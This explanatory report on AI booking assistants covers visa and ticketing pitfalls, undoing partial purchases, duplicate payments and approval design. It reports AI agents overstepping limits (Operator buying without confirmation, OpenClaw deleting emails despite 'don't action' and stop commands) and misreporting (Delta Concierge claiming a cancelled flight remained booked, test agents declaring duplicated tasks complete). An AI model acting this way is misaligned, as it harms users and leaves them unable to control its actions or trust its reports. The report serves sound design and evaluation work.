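An airline can refuse to board a passenger who lacks the right travel documents. The new EU law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists this among the reasonable grounds for refusal, along with health and security. An assistant can therefore buy a valid ticket that the traveller isn't allowed to use.

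Visa rules depend on the passport, so the assistant has to check them for each traveller. If an American and an Indian citizen travel together to Britain and India, the Indian needs a visa for Britain and the American needs one for India. An assistant that checks only the account holder's passport will miss the other traveller's visa requirement.

Separate tickets make the problem worse. A passenger with one ticket for the whole journey can often change planes without passing through border control. With separate tickets, if the travellers have to collect their suitcases in London and check them in again, they must enter the country, even if the stop lasts only three hours and is listed as "transit" on the itinerary.

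The official source can also be hard to pick out. In *AI travel agents?* (Thornhill), a *Financial Times* columnist describes applying for permission to travel through Canada. The top search result, a sponsored link, offered to arrange it for C$99. The Canadian government's own site, much lower on the page, charged C$7. An assistant that takes the first plausible result would have paid about 14 times the official price. Trusting an outdated visa page could do more damage, because the travellers might not discover the mistake until check-in.

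### Why separate tickets matter

With a single ticket, the airline has agreed to take the passenger to the final destination, whereas with separate tickets each airline has agreed to only one flight. The table is based on a comparison in *What are your rights for self-connecting flights*, a guide from AirHelp, a company that handles passengers' claims.

| | One ticket for the whole journey | Separate tickets |
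|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the connection | The airline | The traveller |
| New flight after a missed connection | Free, if the airline caused the delay | The traveller pays again |
| Checked bags | Usually go through to the last airport | The traveller collects them and checks them in again |

Passengers' rights after a missed connection depend on whether they had a single booking or separate tickets, according to *Missed connecting flight* by Konsument Europa, the Swedish office of a European consumer network. Tesco Insurance's *Travel insurance for missed connections* gives the example of a Ryanair flight to Amsterdam that arrives too late for a KLM flight to New York. If the passenger booked the two flights separately, neither airline has to rebook the second one or pay for it.

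In case C, the travellers have three and a half hours in London. They may need 90 minutes to leave the plane, pass the border and collect their bags, and the next airline may close its desk an hour before departure, which would leave one hour to spare. If the plane from Chicago is 70 minutes late, they miss the flight to Istanbul and probably the one to Delhi. The second and third airlines will treat them as no-shows.

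Travellers may lose money on a missed connection even when the seller has promised to protect it. Calder's *19-year-old loses over £500 despite flight connection 'guarantee'* describes a traveller who was flying from Amsterdam to Calgary through Heathrow on two bookings, with nearly three hours between flights. The online agency had promised to protect the connection, but the first plane landed over an hour late, he missed the second, and he lost more than £500. No AI was involved, but an assistant that reads "connection protected" on an agency's page might reasonably treat the connection as safe.

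Separate tickets are sometimes the better choice. Suppose they save the couple $300 but carry a one-in-ten chance of a missed connection that costs $1,500. The average loss is $150, which is less than the saving. A student with a free week might accept that risk, but a couple on their way to a wedding probably wouldn't. An assistant that sorts flights by price makes the choice for them and may never mention the risk. The new EU law will require sellers to make clear before purchase whether a single contract covers the trip. An assistant could do the same anywhere by adding a line such as "If the first flight is late, you may have to buy the other two again."

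### Fares, payment and the ticket itself

Each ticket has its own baggage allowance, and the smallest allowance limits what the travellers can pack unless they pay extra. If the flight from Chicago includes two suitcases per person and the cheapest ticket from Istanbul includes none, baggage fees may make that ticket the most expensive option.

Fare conditions are hard for software to use because companies often publish them as ordinary text instead of in a standard format, as The Business Times notes. A model can read this text, but it may overstate what it has read. *EverydayBench* (2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks on the live web, and the best of 23 setups passed 54.55% of them. The strongest setups lost points most often for claiming more than the web page they cited supported. With an air fare, an agent might report "free cancellation" and leave out the condition "within 24 hours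 of booking".

Booking conditions can also affect one another. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes a simulated airline where a customer with a Basic Economy ticket, the cheapest kind, wanted to move to a cheaper nonstop flight. The rules didn't allow a direct change, so the agent had to pay for an upgrade first and then change the flight, which saved more than the upgrade cost. An assistant would miss this option if it stopped at "Basic Economy can't be changed", and could waste the money if it paid for the upgrade without checking the next step. In another task, the customer wanted the cheapest route from Atlanta to Philadelphia. A run with the Kimi K3 model kept the existing connection through Chicago at $216 and missed one through New York at $207.

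Sometimes the page doesn't show the full price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of sellers' websites, opens with a resort whose page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget can't tell from that page whether the stay is within budget.

The assistant may charge three purchases in different currencies to the same card within a few minutes, and the bank may block the third as suspected fraud. The travellers would then have two tickets that are useless without the third.

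A timeout during booking is worse than a refusal, because the assistant can't tell whether the payment went through. While Thornhill was trying to get home from New Zealand, he thought he had bought two flights through the travel site Expedia, but the page loaded for hours and then timed out. Before paying again or assuming that the first payment worked, an assistant has to look for the booking in the seller's records. Otherwise it may buy the seats twice or leave the couple with none.

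Travellers can have a booking reference and still be unable to fly, because an agency can reserve seats and then fail to issue the tickets. A reservation holds the seats, while a ticket shows that the airline has a contract to carry the passenger. Each ticket has its own number, which the assistant can look for on the airline's site. Nambi Palanivelu of the consultancy Cognizant made the general point to Mills (2026) that AI can recommend a trip, but "the system of record has to commit". His comment appeared in *Seeking Value*, a Newsweek series that Cognizant presents.

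### When cancelling one flight cancels two

In August 2026, Colleen McCarthy, a Delta Air Lines frequent flyer, posted an account of how the airline's assistant had cancelled her flight home. The travel blog View from the Wing examined the messages and refund record she published.

McCarthy used air miles to book a round trip between New York and Los Angeles, then asked the assistant, Delta Concierge, to cancel the flight out and keep the flight back. Concierge replied that it had cancelled the first flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked". But Delta's refund record listed both flights and showed that Delta had returned all 32,400 miles and the $11.20 in taxes. The record read "null" where the refund number should have been. According to McCarthy, Delta's staff then told her that they couldn't restore the trip and that a new one-way flight would cost nearly twice as much.

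An airline may sell a round trip as one ticket with two coupons, one for each flight. Cancelling the ticket cancels both flights, even if the passenger meant to cancel only one. To remove the first flight and keep the second, the airline may have to exchange the whole ticket for a new one at a new price.

The blogger suspects that Concierge either asked for a full cancellation or sent a request that Delta's systems treated as one, and that the language model then described what McCarthy wanted instead of what the system had done. His explanation fits the record, but another fault could have produced the same messages.

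Just before the cancellation, Concierge could have listed every flight the command would remove, giving McCarthy a chance to catch the error. Asking her to repeat her request wouldn't have helped, because it was already clear. A check of the refund record revealed the error only after the flight was gone. The blogger adds that Delta may have been entitled to charge more for a one-way trip, but should have quoted the price and got her agreement first.

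Human agents also make this mistake. The same blog describes a Delta agent who voided a passenger's whole ticket while adjusting part of it, and a Virgin Atlantic agent who cancelled a reader's business-class flight without permission. Virgin eventually paid for a replacement. Nobody has published error rates for the two kinds of agent, so we can't conclude from McCarthy's case that Concierge is worse than the staff. But the same software fault can affect thousands of customers, and Delta had planned in June to extend Concierge from 5% of its app's users to all of them within a month.

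The three one-way tickets in case C avoid this problem but have a similar one. Two people who travel together often share a booking. If one falls ill and asks the assistant to cancel, it has to remove only that passenger from all three bookings. Cancelling an entire booking would also cancel the other passenger's flight.

A traveler who doesn't turn up for the first flight of a round trip can also lose the return, because many airlines cancel the rest of the ticket. The new EU rules will ban this for return flights, but they wouldn't apply to a trip like McCarthy's within the United States.

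### Making a plan and buying it

No public test has asked an assistant to repeatedly buy real tickets for a trip like case C. Researchers have mostly tested planning and purchasing separately.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of planning. It contains 800 requests set in an invented travel market with 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. In 267 of these requests, the trip was impossible because, for example, no flight served the route or the budget was too low. For the other 533, the agent had to submit one complete itinerary, which a fixed program passed only if every part was right. People had checked a perfect answer for every task, so all 800 could be passed.

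The team tested 15 models. The table shows the best two and Grok 4.3, which was close to the middle.

| Model | Nothing invented | Schedule possible | Needs and budget met | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.9% | 44.8% | 32.8% | 17.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76.2% | 15.8% | 23.1% | 7.5% |

Most of GPT-5.6's failures came from needs the traveller hadn't stated. A request might mention elderly or disabled travellers without listing the facilities they require, and GPT-5.6 failed to provide for such needs in 53.7% of the tasks that had them. It was much better at recognising impossible trips, and gave the correct reason for refusing in 97% of them.

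GPT-5.6 also scheduled at least one impossible journey in 13.3% of plans, although the agents could have checked travel times with a free tool that calculated them exactly as the scoring program did. For weaker models the figure rose to 93.8%.

The 46.2% score is too low as a forecast for case C in one respect, because every TREK plan also needed hotels, cars and sights. It is too high in others, because the test had only direct flights and no visas, separate contracts or payments. The current best score may well be higher, since the team couldn't test Claude models from its location and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

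In *TravelEval* (2026), models from 2025 did worse at a simpler requirement, staying within budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, kept to the budget in 31.1% of plans. In TREK, GPT-5.6 met each requirement, including the budget, at least 86.7% of the time, except for unstated needs. The two tests differ too much to measure progress, but budgets no longer seem to be the main difficulty for the best models.

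Agents do better on a single task on one website. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that computer-using agents from Anthropic and OpenAI completed 87.2% and 88.3% of tasks on an accommodation site, respectively. If the assistant in case C had an 87.2% chance of buying each of its three tickets correctly, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about two times in three. On the shopping site in the same test, Anthropic's agent explored successfully in 98.9% of tasks but completed 82.8%, so in many failures it went wrong after the search.

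*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) tested agents on real booking sites. They completed few tasks in full, and none on several of the sites. They usually got the location right, which they entered early, but often missed later requirements, such as a hotel that accepts pets. In case C, the later requirements would be the baggage and the fare conditions.

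A booking can also go through and still break the plan, such as when a flight arrives after the next one has left. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, distinguishes this from a booking that fails, which the system can simply retry. The paper describes a demonstration in which one program plans a trip and language-model agents book its parts. The system checks the whole trip after every booking and makes a new plan if the parts no longer fit. This works in a demonstration, where a wrong booking costs nothing, but in case C the assistant would have to compare all three flights before it paid for the first. Whether it could hold seats or cancel them afterwards would depend on the sellers.

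The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* reports that an agent found a flight on a major airline, paid for it and obtained the ticket after the customer approved the flight and the fare. The companies involved arranged this as a showcase, with a single seller and a direct connection to the airline's offers.

### Two assistants and a plain search

In November 2026, soon after United Airlines barred AI agents from booking its flights, an AFAR reporter tried consumer AI agents. The reporter asked Google's Gemini agent for a nonstop flight to Cancún from any airport near Washington, with fixed dates and baggage requirements. The agent clicked through dozens of pages on Google Flights and took 21 minutes to find a JetBlue flight for $767. It then prompted the reporter for the passenger's details, typed them in slowly and stopped for approval before buying.

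The reporter gave the same requirements to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In under 10 seconds, it found a flight that cost $138 less and linked to the fare. Meta's Muse found the same fare in three minutes, explained the trade-off between a tight layover and more time at the beach, and offered to book the flight.

The comparison covered one route on one day, with one attempt per product. Fares can change within 21 minutes, and agents often take a different path when they repeat a task on the open web, so another run might have found the cheaper flight. The test also measured only price and speed, not how often the products make mistakes. Still, the agent took longer and found a higher fare than a tool from the same company, which shows that more steps don't guarantee a better search.

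Part of the difference probably comes from how the products get their data. An agent that works through a browser has to open menus and wait for pages to load, while a product with a direct connection to airlines' systems can request fares immediately. A user who sees only the final offer may not know which kind of search produced it.

### Where an assistant can help

An assistant can keep checking fares after travellers have bought their tickets. If the fare falls and the ticket allows it, they can cancel, rebook at the lower price and keep the difference as a refund or credit. AFAR names this as the clear benefit that users report, but notes that Expedia and Kayak already send price alerts. An assistant could also read the fare conditions and do the rebooking.

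The case for assistants is stronger when thousands of people need new flights at once. At the start of March 2026, the war in Iran closed the airspace over much of the Middle East. Cripps (2026), in *Closed airports, empty skies*, reported that passengers struggled to reach airlines, each with its own rules. Emirates let people due to fly by 5 March rebook up to 20 March or take a refund. Etihad allowed free rebooking up to 18 March, but only for tickets issued by 28 February with travel dates up to 7 March. A direct line from Istanbul to Delhi crosses Iran, so travellers in case C could have been affected too. An assistant could match each ticket to the right rule in seconds, then check several airlines for seats overnight.

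Over the following weeks the airlines cancelled more than 50,000 flights, according to The Straits Times' *Gulf airspace closures leave Asia-to-Europe travellers stranded and bleeding cash*. One retired couple in Sri Lanka spent days trying to reach Qatar Airways, then flew to Bangkok and waited 10 days before buying new tickets. The detour cost them £5,000. Thornhill, stranded in New Zealand, eventually paid £1,770 each for two tickets through Canada and argued that a personal agent could have made the search much easier.

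An assistant can't create seats, so if millions of people had one, they would all be competing for the same few seats. Some fares between Asia and Europe were also two to five times higher than the month before, so the assistant would need permission to spend far more than the original ticket cost, perhaps while its user was asleep.

An assistant could also make matters worse by accepting a refund. Some passengers were refunded instead of being given another flight, and then had to buy a seat at the new price. One woman whose flight from Phuket to Atlanta was cancelled found seats on the same route for nearly four times what she had paid. The assistant could treat "refund completed" as a success, even though the traveller has lost a claim to a replacement flight worth much more.

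Airlines are building their own tools to handle disruptions. Delta said its assistant raised customer satisfaction by 25 points during disruptions, according to PYMNTS's *Delta AI Assistant Boosts Customer Satisfaction Scores 25 Points During Travel Disruptions* (2026). The figure is Delta's own, from an earnings call a few weeks before McCarthy's complaint, and it doesn't measure whether the bookings were correct. Andrew Jordan of Travelport, which connects airlines to travel agencies, told Mills that disruptions are the hardest part of managing trips with AI.

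In December, Delta was also working with Amazon's cloud business on AWS Greenlight, which lets a company set rules that an agent can't break. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck gives the example of a family of four whose flight is cancelled, where a rule would stop the agent from putting the parents on one plane and an infant on another. The same kind of rule would suit the two travellers in case C, but Delta's version could apply only to Delta's flights. If their plane from Chicago were late, the rule could keep them together on a new flight to London without accounting for the Istanbul ticket they had bought from someone else.

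## Can a half-finished task be undone?

Suppose the assistant in case C has bought the flights to London and Istanbul when another customer takes the last two seats to Delhi. The couple now have tickets only as far as Istanbul, and the assistant has to find out how much of their money it can get back.

The standard solution to this problem within a single database is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If one airline sold all three flights from one database, it could reserve every seat in a single transaction, and a failure on the last flight would release the others. Three sellers with separate databases offer no such guarantee, because none will keep a sale open while the assistant tries the next seller, and none can cancel another's ticket.

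Some software can return an agent to an earlier point in its work. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that this restores the agent's memory to that point but doesn't cancel a booking made since. The agent could then lose its record of the purchase and buy the ticket again.

### A cancellation for every purchase

Database researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s, when long transactions tied up data that shorter ones needed. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a chain of short ones, called a saga. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part already done.

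In case C, each purchase is a step, and cancelling it is the compensating action. When the third purchase fails, the assistant cancels the Istanbul flight and then the London flight, working backwards in case a later step depends on an earlier one. It needs the booking reference for each cancellation, so it has to save each reference when it books.

Reversing the completed steps of a task may recover only part of the loss. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a holiday and then emails a confirmation. It can release the flight at no cost and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the email. For non-refundable tickets, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive check before the purchase, since cancelling afterwards may not recover any money.

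### What the order of purchase costs

In an invented example, a couple's tickets cost $1,200 from Chicago to London, $300 from London to Istanbul and $800 from Istanbul to Delhi. The Delhi flight has a 20% chance of selling out before the assistant can pay, and each of the others has a 2% chance. If any flight sells out, the couple give up the trip.

| Order of purchase | Refundable ticket | Loss if the Delhi flight sells out | Average loss over all attempts |
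|---|---|---|---|
| London, Istanbul, Delhi | None | $1,500 | $312 |
| London, Istanbul, Delhi | Chicago to London | $300 | $58 |
| Delhi, Istanbul, London | None | $0 | $30 |
| London, Delhi, Istanbul | Chicago to London | $0 | $13 |

Buying the scarcest ticket first removes most of the risk, but the couple still lose $1,100 if the Chicago flight sells out after the assistant has bought the other two.

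Let c be the part of a ticket's price that the couple can't recover, and f the chance that the ticket sells out. If tickets sell out independently of one another, the assistant minimizes the average loss by buying them in increasing order of c(1 − f)/f. Cheap tickets and scarce tickets therefore come early, and a fully refundable ticket comes first because its c is zero.

However, a refundable fare usually costs more. If it added $250 to the Chicago ticket, that would use up most of the saving in the second row, whereas changing the order costs nothing. A free hold is better still, because the assistant can reserve seats on one flight while it looks for the others. With holds from all three sellers, it could check the whole trip before paying for anything, as long as no hold expired first.

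The assistant should also look for another flight before it cancels anything. If different seats from Istanbul to Delhi cost $1,100, the couple would pay $300 more than planned but avoid losing $1,500.

### The US 24-hour rule

According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, an airline must either let passengers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a ticket at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment. The rule applies to tickets bought at least seven days before departure. The airline chooses which option to offer, so the assistant has to check which one applies before it pays.

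The rule doesn't entitle passengers to free changes. If the assistant enters the wrong date or misspells a name, it may have to cancel the ticket and buy another at the current price. The rule also doesn't cover tickets from online travel agencies or other third parties, although these sellers may offer similar terms. An assistant that saves $15 by buying the Chicago flight from an agency could give up the couple's right to cancel it.

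The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer Service Plan*, was still in force in July 2026. An earlier edition, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), covers US carriers and foreign carriers that fly to, from or within the United States. The Chicago ticket should qualify if the couple buy it from the airline in time. The rule wouldn't bind the airline that flies from London to Istanbul if that airline never flies to the United States.

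Even if the airline gives a full refund, it has seven business days to return the money to a credit card, and until then the $1,200 charge may use up credit that the couple need for new tickets.

An assistant can also misjudge the refund window. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a test in which a customer wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York only if it was refundable. A DeepSeek agent wrongly treated the booking as less than 24 hours old, and the customer agreed to cancel, believing a full refund was available. The agent then cancelled a reservation that didn't qualify, so the cancellation itself caused the harm, as it did for the Delta customer who lost her flight home.

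### When a payment gets no answer

If the page times out while the assistant is paying for the Delhi flight, the seller may never have received the request, may have sold the seats but failed to deliver the reply, or may still be processing the payment. The assistant sees the same timeout in each case, so it risks buying the seats twice if it retries and not getting them if it doesn't.

Strong models usually check a service's records before they repeat a request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models with simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes.

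The models did much worse when the request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after they sent it. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, so 56% of episodes ended with a duplicate. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%, because no error prompted the models to check.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using records that updated slowly, and they timed their wait from the error message without knowing when the original request would take effect.

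Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose one payment has disappeared and another will go through after a long delay. Until the delayed payment goes through, every check gives the same result for both. An assistant that always obtains the seats when a payment disappears must eventually pay again, perhaps after ten minutes. If a delayed payment takes longer than that, the assistant buys the seats twice.

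A known limit on the delay would solve this, but few services publish one. In a test with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking resulted in exactly one action in 84% of episodes. Each episode took about 50 simulated minutes, and the last seats to Delhi could easily sell out in that time.

The assistant can avoid the wait by using an idempotency key, a unique label that its software attaches to a request, such as "delhi-two-seats-001". The seller stores the label with the result of the purchase. If the same label arrives again, the seller returns the original result instead of selling more seats, so the assistant can repeat the request until it gets an answer.

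When Li made keys available for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 delayed requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. But keys can expire (after 24 hours at some payment firms), and a request resent after that counts as a new payment.

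*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found much higher duplicate rates than Li's 0.5% in a test with two small open models. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when no faults occurred, but when a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Software that automatically resent failed requests caused duplicates in 53% of trials. These retries probably explain much of the difference from Li's result, since Li also found that they cut the share of episodes with exactly one action from 72% to 50%. When every service in *UndoBench* supported keys, two commercial models recovered 97% of the time.

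When a fault interrupted a change halfway through, neither simple retries nor keys rescued any trial in the four workflows tested. Checking before retrying rescued 26%, all in one workflow where the agent could see what remained to be done. In case C, a comparable fault would mean the airline had taken the couple's money and made a reservation but hadn't issued the tickets. Paying again wouldn't fix that, and airline staff might have to issue the tickets by hand.

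### What remains on an ordinary website

Idempotency keys work only where the seller supports them. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a common way to send them over the web, but the October 2025 version was still a draft.

An assistant that clicks through a website usually can't add a key to identify a repeated request, because the site's own code writes the request. The site might recognise a second click on the same "Pay" button as a repeat. But if the assistant starts again from the search page, the site will probably treat the booking as a new order.

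The assistant can still check the seller's list of bookings, the user's email and the card account. A pending card charge suggests the payment reached the bank, but it doesn't prove the airline issued a ticket. If the answer is still unclear, phoning the seller is safer than guessing. In Li's tests, agents produced duplicates less often when they couldn't check whether an action had gone through (13%) than when they could (about 30%). Without a record to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. But a real airline may keep the caller on hold for an hour.

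The best choice then depends on the refund terms. If the couple can cancel a duplicate ticket for free, paying again may be better than risking the last two seats. If the tickets cost $800 and aren't refundable, the assistant should first find out whether the original payment went through. It also needs to tell the user it is uncertain, which Li's agents rarely did. They reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes where they had duplicated an action.

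### Software that rolls back an agent's work

Few researchers have built ways for agents to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer through its screen lacked both the tendency and the ability to recover by themselves.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation very close to case C. An agent had to book separate flights for three people, one at a time. The test forced the third booking to fail, and the agent had to cancel the other two.

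The RAC system logs every tool call and pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". When something fails, it retries or looks for an alternative, then works backwards through the log to reverse earlier actions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans in advance how to reverse its actions, succeeded once, and ordinary agents never did, even with instructions on how to recover. With GPT-5.4, all the systems failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a clean cancellation.

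Automatic rollback can also get out of control. In another test, the researchers gave SagaLLM an impossible scheduling task and removed its usual limits. It kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code, so the original might behave differently. RAC can miss side effects because it assumes that any action without a known compensation has none. It would therefore ignore an email the agent had already sent.

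Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, can hold back an irreversible action until the rest of the task is settled. They tested it with GPT-4.1 on simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at every tool call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects. Replaying the work from saved checkpoints completed 16, and most other methods completed two at most. Atomix's advantage was clearer in an email test, where it blocked all 500 emails that the agent shouldn't have sent and released all 500 valid ones. This only works if someone has correctly labelled email as irreversible.

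In case C, Atomix could wait until all three tickets are bought before sending the message that tells the couple's family when they will land. But it can't ensure that the three purchases either all succeed or all fail. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software at the agent's level can't guarantee this across different outside systems, because one system may accept a request before another rejects the next one.

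### Copy, verify, then delete

To move a document between two platforms, the assistant should copy it, open the copy at its destination, and only then delete the original. If the work stops halfway, the user has two files instead of none. In case B, the assistant has no reason to delete anything, because the consulate needs only a copy.

Overwriting a file also deletes its old contents. *Lost in Recovery* describes an agent that successfully organises a folder but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Saving the converted medical file under a new name avoids this. Restoring a backup can cause a similar loss. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that replacing a shared file can erase a colleague's later work, so the assistant should check for newer changes before restoring anything.

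Researchers disagree about whether a mistaken message can be put right. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats an erroneous notification as something a cancellation message can offset, while Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications as irreversible. Which is right probably depends on what the message contains. If the assistant gives a driver the wrong pickup time, a correction works if the driver reads it soon enough. If it sends a stranger a link to the medical file, it can withdraw the link, but the stranger may already have downloaded the file.

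### Why an ambulance delay can't be undone

If the assistant in case A wrongly orders a car, it can cancel the car and perhaps recover the fare, but nothing can restore the minutes the father has lost.

If the assistant can't tell whether an emergency call connected, it should call again immediately and say that this may be a second report, even though it shouldn't immediately retry a payment in the same situation. A dispatcher can combine two reports about the same patient, but can't respond to one that never arrived. The assistant should cancel the car only after the dispatcher confirms that an ambulance is coming, because until then the car may be the only vehicle on its way.

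## When should the assistant ask first, and do people's approvals catch mistakes?

Asking for confirmation just before an action that is difficult or expensive to undo gives the user a last chance to prevent a mistake. But confirmation takes time, and it helps only if the user reads the request, spots the mistake and refuses.

### Weighing a question against the wait

Let p be the chance that the planned action is wrong, c the chance that the user would catch the mistake if asked, and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. On average, asking prevents a loss of p × c × L. If K is the loss caused by asking and waiting for an answer, the assistant should ask when p × c × L is greater than K.

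Suppose the assistant in case C is about to pay $1,200 for a non-refundable ticket. There is a 3% chance that it has the wrong date, airport or name, and a 70% chance that the couple would notice the mistake if asked. Asking therefore saves an average of 0.03 × 0.7 × $1,200, or about $25. If they have a phone in hand, answering takes half a minute, so the assistant should ask. If they are asleep and there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $300 before morning, waiting costs $30 on average, slightly more than it saves. The assistant could avoid this dilemma by asking before they go to bed or by holding the seats overnight.

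These numbers are invented, but changing them shows what makes a question worthwhile. "Shall I go ahead?" doesn't show the date, so the couple might catch only one mistake in ten, and the question would be worth $3.60. If someone noticed the mistake in time to cancel for a full refund, and the couple lost only $60 by rebooking at a higher fare, even a good question would be worth just $1.26.

The idea is older than language models. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued that automated agents should compare the expected cost of acting with that of deferring to the user.

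In case A, the harm from waiting outweighs everything else. Suppose the assistant is ready to call the dispatch centre near the father and asks the daughter to approve. Four times out of five, she answers within 10 seconds. Otherwise she has put her phone away and answers after 15 minutes. The average delay is about three minutes, nearly all of it from the times she doesn't see the question. If her father's heart stopped early in those 15 minutes and nobody was with him, he would have almost no chance of surviving.

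Asking the daughter first would also do little to prevent a needless ambulance trip, because she is in another city and may not know whether her father needs one. A needless trip burdens other patients as well as the family, but the assistant should still call the ambulance and tell her at the same time.

An assistant that asks for approval also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. Without a reply, it should not buy a non-refundable ticket, but it should place an emergency call. A prompt that simply waits on the screen holds up the emergency call as well as the purchase.

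### Stakes, reversibility and reach

An assistant can rarely estimate p, c and L for each action, so developers sort actions into groups. The non-profit Partnership on AI proposes three factors for deciding how much automatic monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to reach and do. These factors also suit the decision about whether to ask first.

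Its examples of high stakes include access to sensitive personal data and tasks that affect someone's health, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes. Payments and deletions are irreversible. Some actions in another company's system fall between reversible and irreversible, because that company sets the conditions for reversing them, as an airline does with refunds. An agent's affordances grow when it chooses and combines its own tools, or keeps memories between sessions.

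High stakes and irreversibility both raise L. Giving an agent wide affordances can raise p and lower c, because its failures are then more likely to be subtle or to spread from step to step. For example, a couple who see only the final purchase may not realise that it depends on a date the assistant misread last week and saved in its memory.

These factors work badly if the software looks only at the type of action. Ordering a car for the sick father is scheduling, which is on the low-stakes list, but it also affects his health, which is on the high-stakes list.

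### What OpenAI and Meta promise

Operator, a browser agent OpenAI launched in early 2025, needed the user's explicit confirmation for actions such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it could not buy or sell stocks, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. NZ Herald reported that on highly sensitive sites such as banks, Operator stopped working unless the user watched the browser window. Futurism objected that these checks undercut the point of an agent, because the user couldn't walk away from the computer.

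NZ Herald also reported that Operator, while looking for cheap eggs, bought some without the required confirmation and paid $18.24 in tips, delivery and other fees. Operator then reported the wrong total, probably because the checkout page hid some of the charges.

OpenAI's current rules give users more choice. Dots follow the same app permissions as the rest of ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, and OpenAI lists four levels. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes a change. With "Allow read actions", it asks only before making changes. With "Allow low-risk actions", it also makes changes that OpenAI considers minor without asking, and with "Allow all actions", it does anything the app supports without asking. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", but users may find it in a single app's settings.

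An action may need more review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include emails, changes to files, purchases and the sharing of health information, which cover almost every important step in cases B and C. ChatGPT may also refuse a risky action outright instead of asking. If it refused to transfer the medical file at 16:50, the user would need to know immediately.

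Dots also come with built-in rules for when to act alone, and users can add their own. When a dot researches ways to help without being asked, OpenAI restricts it to read-only tools, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the user's computer.

Meta's assistant, Muse, proposes an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. SiliconANGLE reported that Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action, and that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For purchases, users choose Allow or Deny before any of Muse's checkout methods goes ahead, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things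 inside WhatsApp*.

This protects users only if the policies are narrow enough. In the keyboard sale, "Allow Always" was so broad that a stranger got the seller's address without further approval.

### An instruction is not a barrier

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Her instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to", according to Waxell's *Why AI Agents Bypass Human Approval*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and kept deleting while she sent it stop commands from her phone.

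Yue works on making AI systems do what people intend, and her instruction was clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concludes from the incident that a limit stated in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. If the model writes a delete command despite the instruction, and the harness runs every command it receives, the emails will be deleted.

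The harness itself has to enforce the limit by holding each delete command until the user approves it, whatever the model has written. Likewise, a stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools instead of sending the model another message.

The same distinction may explain the egg purchase. OpenAI's system card describes reducing risk by "encouraging the model to adhere to this policy", which suggests that Operator's confirmations depended at least partly on the model's own behaviour.

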